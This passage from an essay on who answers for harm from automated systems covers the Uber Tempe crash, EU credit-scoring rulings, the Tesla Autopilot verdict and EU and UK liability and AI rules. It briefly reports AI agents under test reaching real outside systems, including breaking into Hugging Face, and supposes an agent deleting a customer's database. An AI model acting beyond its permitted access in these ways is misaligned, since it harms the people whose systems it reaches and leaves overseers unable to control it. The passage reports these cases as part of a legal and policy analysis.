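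The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, its failure to deal with their complacency, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Ranking the causes this way does not establish legal guilt, because the board does not assign fault and no one may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

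In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can protect an automated system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a failure that he or she had only limited power to prevent.

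One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the gauge the operators relied on misled them. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse, but she objects that "human error" generally refers to the operators and rarely to the people who designed the control room.

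Tempe largely fits this pattern. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. The operator, the person closest to the event, was the only one criminally convicted, although investigators found failures throughout the company. But she had more control than Elish's term implies. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on misleading information, whereas she had a clear view of the road and was breaking a rule she had learned in training. She was not merely a scapegoat, but it was unfair that the people who removed the second operator and disabled the car's automatic emergency braking faced no comparable consequence.

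The idea of a crumple zone fits the benefit schemes less well. Inquiries in both countries placed most of the blame on people far from individual decisions, and few people outside those agencies could name a caseworker who had sent a demand. Elish offers a likely reason. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Robodebt and the Dutch affair became scandals gradually, as thousands of similar complaints made it implausible to blame individual employees.

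However, people close to the decision, the claimants, did take the blame while those schemes were running. Australian recipients had to prove that they were not in debt, and Dutch parents, in the Speaker's words, became "fraudsters" overnight. Elish allows that blame can fall on people outside a system, such as human drivers who are blamed for running into an overcautious self-driving car. On this wider reading, blaming claimants protected the reputations of the software and the ministers behind it for several years.

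AI agents often act with no operator present to take the blame. In 2026, agents being tested reached real outside systems, and their developers traced this partly to their own test setup. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, warn that calling such an agent "autonomous" can seem to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible. Blaming the agent may be worse than blaming an operator, because an agent cannot face questions or bear a penalty, and nobody with a stake in the matter will appeal on its behalf.

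### How far the three cases can be trusted

Inquiries start with a disaster and work backwards, and the records of almost any disaster contain a warning. If 100 government projects went ahead despite a lawyer's written doubts and five failed badly, investigators would find an ignored warning in all five. They might reasonably call it decisive, although the other 95 projects ignored similar warnings without a scandal. To know how much the warnings mattered, investigators would also need the failure rate among projects where no lawyer objected.

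Knowing the outcome also changes how an earlier choice looks. Uber's decision to put one person in each car now seems reckless, but if the pedestrian had crossed ten seconds later, the company's records might have shown the decision only as an efficient use of staff. It was equally risky either way. A fair judgement of the managers should depend on what they could have known at the time, so the 18 phone violations are stronger evidence against them than the death is.

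The question an inquiry is asked influences where it finds the cause. Holmes had to establish how, why and by whom Robodebt was set up, which helps explain why much of her report concerns choices made in 2015. The second Dutch committee had to examine decades of fraud policy. The American board had to explain a single collision, and it named the probable cause as the inattention of an operator whose phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Given different instructions, each inquiry might have divided the blame differently on the same facts.

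The claim about what would have prevented the harm is better supported in the Volvo case than in the Australian one, because engineers could test whether a similar car stopped for a dummy. No one can test what the Australian government would have done if the cabinet submission had been more careful. Ministers who were determined to save money might have changed the law and carried on.

One crash also reveals little about ordinary trips on the same road. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Presumably some of those operators braked in time. A count of how often they did, and how often the car stopped without their help, would be better evidence about the value of a person in the driver's seat than one crash in which both failed.

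## How courts and liability law assign responsibility after harm

A court usually rules on a single case, such as a refused loan or a crash, and rarely has such a count. It must decide who owes what to whom, and sometimes it must first work out which of the many choices behind an automated outcome was the decision. In the EU, this question arises under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the union's main privacy law.

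### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. The person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

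Green pointed out that an organisation can get around the word "solely" in rules of this kind by having somebody click "approve". Two companies can also split the work. One calculates a score and says it decides nothing, while an employee of the other reads the score and refuses the loan.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a split of this kind in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. It was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients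 made the actual decisions.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a significant enough effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that somebody will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for its effect, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

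The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ the detailed explanation that the GDPR requires from whoever makes an automated decision. The lender might have owed her one, but it generally would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score. The bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were in much the same position, since customers asked them for reasons they did not have. The ruling lets a customer seek the explanation from the company that produced the score.

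This is a legal version of the claim that people upstream have often made much of a decision before anyone reviews it. But it depends on how often reviewers follow the tool. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score has plainly determined the outcome. Allegheny County's screeners closed about a third of the reports that their tool labelled mandatory, so it would be harder to argue that the tool had decided those cases. The Court did not say how often reviewers must follow a score for the score to count as the decision. A lender could try to avoid the ruling by telling staff to approve a few more low-scoring applicants, which would help customers only if the staff chose them for good reasons.

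The ruling rightly gives SCHUFA the duty to explain, but SCHUFA cannot provide everything the customer needs. An employee who intervenes on a customer's behalf can correct a false entry and recalculate the score, while only the bank can lend the money.

### What the company has to explain

The CJEU considered what that duty requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found she could not afford it. The assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

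An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the company should give CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges that produced the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had told the truth.

The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people could not use them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. A company cannot refuse to give an explanation on the grounds that its system is too complex.

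A company cannot refuse access to information simply by claiming a trade secret. To protect one, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

The purpose of all this is to let people understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). Ana would have needed both an explanation and her data to do that. If the agency had told her that a lower income would have put her score below 0.6, she would have known which figure to check. To find the two identical payroll entries, she would have had to request her data, a separate right under the GDPR. Neither would have helped much before her payment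 stopped unless the agency had offered it without being asked.

Enforcing the right can also be slow. An Austrian court decided in CK's favour in October 2019, but she was still trying to make the company comply when the CJEU ruled in the case in February 2025.

### Dividing the fault for one crash

The European cases are about who must explain a decision. When someone has died, the dispute is more often about who pays, and American juries can assign each party a percentage of the responsibility.

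On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that this left McGee with about two-thirds of the fault. He had already settled with the plaintiffs.

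Tesla bears a third of the fault and has to pay only that share of the compensation. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla owes him $23.1 million, and it owes Benavides's estate another $19.5 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla does not share with the driver, bringing the total it owes to about $243 million.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in the course of arguing for Tesla:

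- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road;
- a camera to check that he was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Florida courts use two tests to judge a product's design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. In both cases, the court must consider what was technically known when the manufacturer made the product.

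In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) answered that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car sold anywhere in 2019 would have stopped in time. The Chamber of Commerce adds that cars that braked for objects outside their lane would have stopped for things that were not in the way and risked being hit from behind.

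These arguments are good against the third feature but weaker against the first two, because a car can refuse to switch Autopilot on, or notice that the driver is looking at the floor, without recognising a parked SUV. McGee's admission does not show that he was the only cause, since a crash can have two causes, either of which somebody could have removed.

It is hard to know whether McGee would have watched the road if Autopilot had been unavailable, since he might have bent down for his phone anyway. The plaintiffs say he was misled about how safe the system was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, Tesla's earlier choices made him less attentive, and the case resembles the precondition argument. Tesla partly concedes the general point in its motion, where it says that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers.

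Tesla and its supporters also point out that other manufacturers did not fit the missing features in 2019. American negligence law has long treated such evidence as relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeal court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although hardly any owners supplied them at the time. The court thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. *The T.J. Hooper* does not settle the Tesla case, where the verdict was about a defective product and inadequate warnings, but its reasoning carries over.

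The jury did not explain how it arrived at 33 percent, and a different jury could have reached 20 or 50 percent on the same evidence. An earlier jury cleared Tesla in a case brought by a driver who had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The plaintiffs in the later case were bystanders, who had not chosen to use Autopilot and could not be blamed for how someone else used it.

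The trial judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The court had not ruled by 9 November 2026, when Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was urging it to set the verdict aside.

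### Moving responsibility from the driver to a company

Autopilot required McGee to keep watching the road, which gave the jury a reason to blame him. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that do not require anyone to watch the road, and it makes a company responsible for how such a car drives itself.

The government must first authorise the vehicle, which has to be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road, ready to step in. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle also needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must have a good reputation and enough money, and must keep the vehicle up to standard while it is authorised. The government can fine the company or withdraw the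 authorisation, and hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime.

The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. But the user must still insure the car, keep it roadworthy, make sure that children wear seat belts, and stay fit to drive.

The user must also take over when the car signals. Suppose a car drives itself on motorways and, as it nears an exit, gives the user ten seconds to take the wheel. The company remains responsible for the driving during those ten seconds. After that the user loses the immunity, even if he or she has not taken the wheel. The car is still supposed to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, perhaps by stopping, because people fall ill or fail to hear alarms.

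In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, so injured people can be compensated before anyone establishes who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the cost from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

The Act matches responsibility to usable authority better than the American verdict does, because it does not hold people responsible for failing to watch a road they were told they need not watch. But it depends heavily on the authorisation being right, and it leaves out cars that still need a driver's attention, so neither someone in McGee's position nor an operator supervising a test car, as in Tempe, would get immunity in Britain. The Act does make it an offence to market such cars in a way that could confuse drivers about whether the cars can drive themselves.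 In June 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027, so the courts have yet to test how well the Act divides responsibility between user and company.

### Software suppliers and the autonomy defence

Nobody licenses most decision software in this way, and its suppliers often say that the customer is responsible. Derek Mobley is challenging that claim in a federal court in California. Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and that every employer turned him down. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

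American employment discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. Workday argued that it was neither, because its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, alleged that the software did part of the employers' work by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge distinguished this from selling an employer a spreadsheet, which does not recommend or reject candidates.

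Lin's reasoning is close to the CJEU's in the SCHUFA case. Both courts looked at what the software did and gave little weight to the supplier's statement that somebody else decided. But Lin was ruling only on whether the allegations, if true, would be enough. In May 2025 she also let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. That group may be enormous, because Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Neither of her rulings decided whether the tools discriminate. Treating Workday as an agent also does not excuse the employers, who chose to use its tools and could have compared the rejection rates of older and younger applicants.

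Under California law, a supplier or an employer cannot defend itself by arguing that the software acted autonomously. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars that defence for any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that a plaintiff claims caused harm.

The law still allows a defendant to argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's database. The developer can't defend itself just by saying that the agent did it, but it can argue that the customer gave the agent permission to delete files and ignored a warning. The law does not create a claim, so the plaintiff must already have a valid one.

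Matthias's argument that nobody can fairly answer for a machine that learns would therefore fail as a complete defence in California. His point about prediction would still matter in deciding what was foreseeable. That seems the right outcome, because a developer who took sensible care and was surprised would still have a defence.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU has gone further for physical harm. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a car sold a month before that date normally stays under the 1985 rules, even if it crashes in 2030.

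Under the revised directive, software counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet, unless it is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer could previously escape liability by showing that the product had no defect when it went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from something the manufacturer still controls, such as an update, or the failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that substantially changes somebody else's product and puts it into use can become liable as its manufacturer.

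This change bears on when accountability should attach. The old rule tied liability to a single moment, much like a release approval, while the new one extends it for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product. That makes more sense for a model that the company can alter overnight.

Injured people also get help with evidence. If a claimant shows a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try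 to rebut each presumption.

If a hospital's insulin pump overdoses a patient after a software update, the patient could never work out which line of code was responsible. Under these rules the patient might not need to, and the company would have to produce its test results or have the court resolve the doubt against it.

The directive would not help Ana because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. A family could claim for photographs that an AI agent deleted, but a company could not claim for its sales records. Because the directive excludes discrimination and lost income by itself, it does not cover most of the automated decisions that governments, banks and employers make about people. The European Commission had proposed common rules to help people prove that someone was at fault for harm from an AI system, but in February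 2025 it announced that it would withdraw them. Each country's law still governs those claims.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product directive into their own law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of a new Product Liability Act in September 2025. Delay in any country would hurt claimants there, because people generally cannot rely on a directive itself when suing a private company.

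The directive also treats shared fault differently from Florida. A manufacturer owes an injured person the full amount even if a third party's mistake contributed to the harm, though the person's own carelessness can reduce it. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed Angulo the whole $70 million rather than $23.1 million, and could have tried to recover the other $46.9 million from McGee. The division of fault might have been the same, but Tesla, rather than Angulo, would have borne the loss if McGee could not pay. It seems fairer for the manufacturer to bear that loss than for the man who was standing beside the SUV.

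### What a reviewer can fairly be blamed for

If a manufacturer can recover part of what it pays from a careless driver, a bank or a supplier might try to recover part of what it pays from a careless reviewer. For this reason, some people object to giving anyone a formal duty to oversee a system, which the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk uses. Once a document names an overseer, an injured person can argue that the overseer failed to do what the document says, even if nobody could have caught the error.

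Under existing negligence law, liability depends in principle on whether people took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in their position and, if they did not, whether that care would have prevented the harm. A reviewer who could not see the duplicate wages was not careless in missing them. If no reasonable check would have revealed them, failing to check did not cause the loss.

A well-known American formula makes this more exact. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are careless if they leave out a precaution when

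$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Juries seldom see the formula, but it is useful for working out whose carelessness is at issue.

The bank whose reviewers have 63 seconds for each loan decision can be negligent for leaving no time to call an applicant's employer, even when a reviewer who skips the call acts reasonably. If a ten-minute call has a 1 percent chance of preventing a wrongful refusal that would cost the applicant €2,000, it is worth €20 on average. If the call costs the bank €5 in wages, the bank is careless to leave no time for it. Only the bank can hire more staff, so a reviewer would have to take the ten minutes from nine or ten other files. If checking each of those files saves an applicant €3 on average, the call would cost other applicants about €29, and the reviewer is right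 not to make it.

The usual reply to the objection is that liability can be shared without giving everyone a portion. Where juries assign percentages of fault, a person who was not at fault should get zero. Employers also generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so a claimant will usually sue the bank, which has more money than the employee.

In practice the protection is less complete. Doctors and other professionals can be sued in their own names, and they can face a case for years even if they win. The Key Largo crash was still in the courts more than seven years later. Criminal law offers less protection, since a conviction is not divided into percentages of fault. Hindsight can mislead jurors as it does investigators, and they may assign a reviewer 10 percent of the fault just because the reviewer signed the form.

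Measurements could correct for that. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a plainly dangerous command, would help an employee who made the same mistake show that it was not unusual. That wouldn't prove the employee took reasonable care, since ordinary behaviour can be careless, as it was in the tugboat case. But if a bank plants errors among its files and finds that reviewers notice only one in twenty of a certain kind, it knows that its safeguard does not work for those errors. If a similar error later harms a customer, the test result is evidence in the reviewer's favour and against the bank.

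An organisation could also set out in advance the checks it expects. Ana's agency might tell caseworkers to compare the payroll entries, read any letter from the employer and refer the case to someone else if the income looks odd. If a caseworker did these things and an error still got through, the agency would be liable rather than the caseworker. Caseworkers who had time for the checks but skipped them would have to explain why. Because caseworkers might stop looking once they had finished the list, the agency would still have to require them not to ignore obvious warnings outside it, such as a claimant insisting on the phone that she has only one job.

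## How regulation divides duties before harm occurs

A court would look at the agency's list of checks only after somebody had lost money, but regulation can require such arrangements in advance. The European Union's AI Act sets out in unusual detail what the supplier of a system and the organisation using it must each do for the people who oversee it.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. Most of its requirements for decision systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. Some of these are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, hiring and deciding who is entitled to public benefits. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk and should be exempt, but not if the system profiles individuals, as the software in Ana's case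 does.

### A system that people can oversee

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Before release, the provider must identify suitable oversight measures and either build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The system must enable the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

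- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these areas could get someone arrested or turned back at a border, so the waiver may remove the check for the people who most need it.

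The rule on automation bias requires very little. A provider could add a warning to the screen and say it had made reviewers aware of the problem, but their decisions might not change. Participants in the European hiring and lending experiment received a similar warning and still followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one.

### People who are able to oversee it

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

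Together, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act nearly write the precondition argument into law. Most of the policies Green surveyed only required a person to be involved, whereas the Act makes two organisations responsible for giving that person usable authority. The table compares their duties with the preconditions Gaube and colleagues list.

| What the reviewer needs | Who must provide it | What the two articles leave open |
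|---|---|---|
| Relevant information, in time | The provider, and the deployer for data it controls | Whether the screen must show the records behind a total |
| A fair chance of noticing it | The provider through the interface, the deployer through training and support | How many minutes each case gets |
| The ability to judge it | The provider through interpretable output, the deployer through training | Whether reviewers learn how past cases turned out |
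| Authority, skill and willingness | The deployer | Targets that discourage overrides |
| An action that works | The provider, by making it possible to override and stop the system | How long the deployer waits before acting on an output |

Neither article mentions time. "Necessary support" could reasonably include time, since training is little use to a bank reviewer who has 63 seconds for each loan. The bank could reply that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its resources. A court may have to decide between these readings.

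Many deployers may not reach this question. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has published a practitioner's warning that teams tend to cite an organisation chart as proof that they meet the oversight duty. A chart would not show whether Ana's caseworker has ever cleared a flag.

The EU has meanwhile relaxed a more general training duty. The original Act required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff knew enough about AI. An amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now requires them only to take measures to support this knowledge, not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers considered the old duty too burdensome, especially for smaller companies. Article 26 of the Act still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems but sets no test of competence.

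In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) make the broader criticism that the rules assume people can oversee AI but provide no way to develop that ability. They want schools, professional courses and adult education to teach it, but their paper is conceptual and has no data on whether such teaching works. Teaching also would not enable a caseworker to spot a duplicate payroll entry that the screen does not display.

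### The gap between provider and deployer

The provider has to choose the oversight measures, but the deployer knows the office where people will use them. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together* that this split is a serious flaw. The Act treats the deployer largely as someone who carries out the provider's measures, and it does not oblige the two to cooperate before the system's first use. Providers must collect information about performance after release, so they may learn that a measure does not work, but only after it has failed people.

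Corrêa and colleagues also point out that Article 14 mostly covers technical measures, such as interfaces, and does not explicitly mention organisational ones. They fear too much of the burden will fall on the individual overseer, the "last and weakest link" in the chain.

Suppose the software supplier includes a button for clearing flags and tells users to check the recorded income. The agency trains its caseworkers and authorises them to clear flags. The supplier doesn't know that caseworkers have only 20 minutes for each flag, and the agency doesn't know that the software counts some wages twice. An inspector could visit both organisations, find their paperwork in order, and miss the combination of double-counted wages and short reviews that stopped Ana's payment.

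An essay on AI risk published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes a general weakness of AI rules: each organisation reduces the hazards in its own component, but nobody checks whether their combined efforts reduce harm.

A provider could narrow the gap by measuring how long a competent person needs to check a flag and writing that time into the instructions for use, which the Act requires deployers to follow. An agency that allowed less time would then have to explain why. Few providers would do this voluntarily, because their system would look more expensive to staff than a competitor's with vaguer instructions. A technical standard requiring every provider to publish a tested review time would remove that disadvantage.

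### An assessment without an approval

Some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ana's agency and the bank would both have to make this assessment. A private employer that screens job applicants with software like Workday's generally would not, although hiring is also on the high-risk list.

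The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and which specific harms they might suffer. It must also explain how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the regulator.

Canada's assessment can trigger a requirement for senior approval. Under Article 27, a deployer needs no permission to proceed once it has notified the regulator. It has to describe its oversight, but does not have to provide the evidence that Green wanted. The agency could truthfully report that five trained caseworkers can override the software without having tested how many errors they notice.

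The duty applies to the first use, but if the deployer later considers part of the assessment out of date, it must update that part. The operations manager's lower threshold more than doubled the monthly flags, which surely affects how well people can oversee the system, but the agency decides whether to revise its description.

The 2026 amendments let deployers refer to, or copy from, the data protection assessment that privacy law already requires. This avoids some duplicated work, but it could also encourage an agency to reuse a document about the security of Ana's records when it should be assessing what happens to her if those records are wrong.

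### When a deployer becomes a provider

An organisation that changes a system can take on the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Suppose Ana's agency buys a general-purpose chatbot to summarise letters and later has it rank claimants by their risk of fraud. The agency must then meet the design requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. Lowering the threshold would probably not give the agency these duties if the original provider had planned for users to adjust it.

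This rule is fair in principle, because the agency chose the new purpose and the chatbot's maker may not know about it. However, an agency with caseworkers and no engineers may be unable to do a provider's job. The amended article therefore requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing.

The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If a chatbot company put that in its standard terms, an agency that ignored it would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. The Act separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it, but a supplier that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign one.

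These amendments also have a limited effect on the gap between Articles 14 and 26. They oblige the original provider to help a new one, but an agency that buys a high-risk system and uses it as intended remains a deployer, so it is not entitled to that help.

Responsibility is harder still to assign when a company adapts a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle this. The Commission's guidance treats the company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most adaptation uses far less. Computing power is easy to count but a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since a small amount of extra training can remove a safeguard.

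### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses, including Ana's, on 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed that to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, so keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive.

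A supplier that has lawfully sold one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it makes a significant change to that design. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, but none for those meant for private companies.

The exemption spares suppliers from redesigning every product at once, but it may discourage improvements. If a bank's supplier rebuilt its review screen to show the records behind each score, the regulator might regard the rebuild as a significant change. The supplier would then have to bring the whole system up to standard, and could save money by leaving the screen unchanged.

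Some product manufacturers may also get lighter duties. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product-safety laws protect people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements. It can limit the provider's duties under Article 14 in this way, but not the deployer's duties under Articles 26 and 27.

Once the duties apply, violating Article 26 or the rules for providers can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. A supplier with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Article 27 is not on the Act's list of violations that carry this fine, so any penalty for skipping the rights assessment has to come from national law. Each country also decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so Ana's agency might be exempt.

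### Models, uses or companies

The high-risk rules mostly regulate uses, but whether that is the best place to intervene is disputed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made an influential case for regulating the most capable models, arguing that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that misuse is hard to stop once a model is widely available. Very few companies can afford to train such models, so a regulator could supervise all of them but could not inspect every business that uses one. A safeguard added during training also protects people when a deployer is careless.

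The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that harm depends on context that a model doesn't have. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for an advertising campaign or a fraud. A developer who made the model refuse such requests would block advertisers as well.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay finds many such criticisms convincing and compares AI harm to the flooding after Hurricane Katrina. The authorities responded with a $14.5 billion flood control system, but this did not repair the weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure that had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses, with help from outside experts, but would not ask them to assess the wider risks a model might pose to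 society.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for rules that apply to a developer because of its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research. A large developer may replace its main model several times a year, while its security practices and its treatment of employees who raise concerns last much longer. Rules for companies can also cover a model that has no customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, there was no released product or deployer to regulate.

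However, a large company can comply in ways that change little. The Knight essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators are looking for. A spending threshold would also miss a small firm that built something dangerous cheaply.

Regulating uses makes the most sense for decisions like Ana's, because a model's developer cannot see the threshold, the caseload or how Ana will pay her rent. Rules for companies seem better suited to damage done during training and testing, and rules for models seem better suited to abilities that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

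The EU's new ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent also divides duties for one harm between release and use. A provider may not release a system designed to make such images, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make them. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

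### California, Colorado, New York and Singapore

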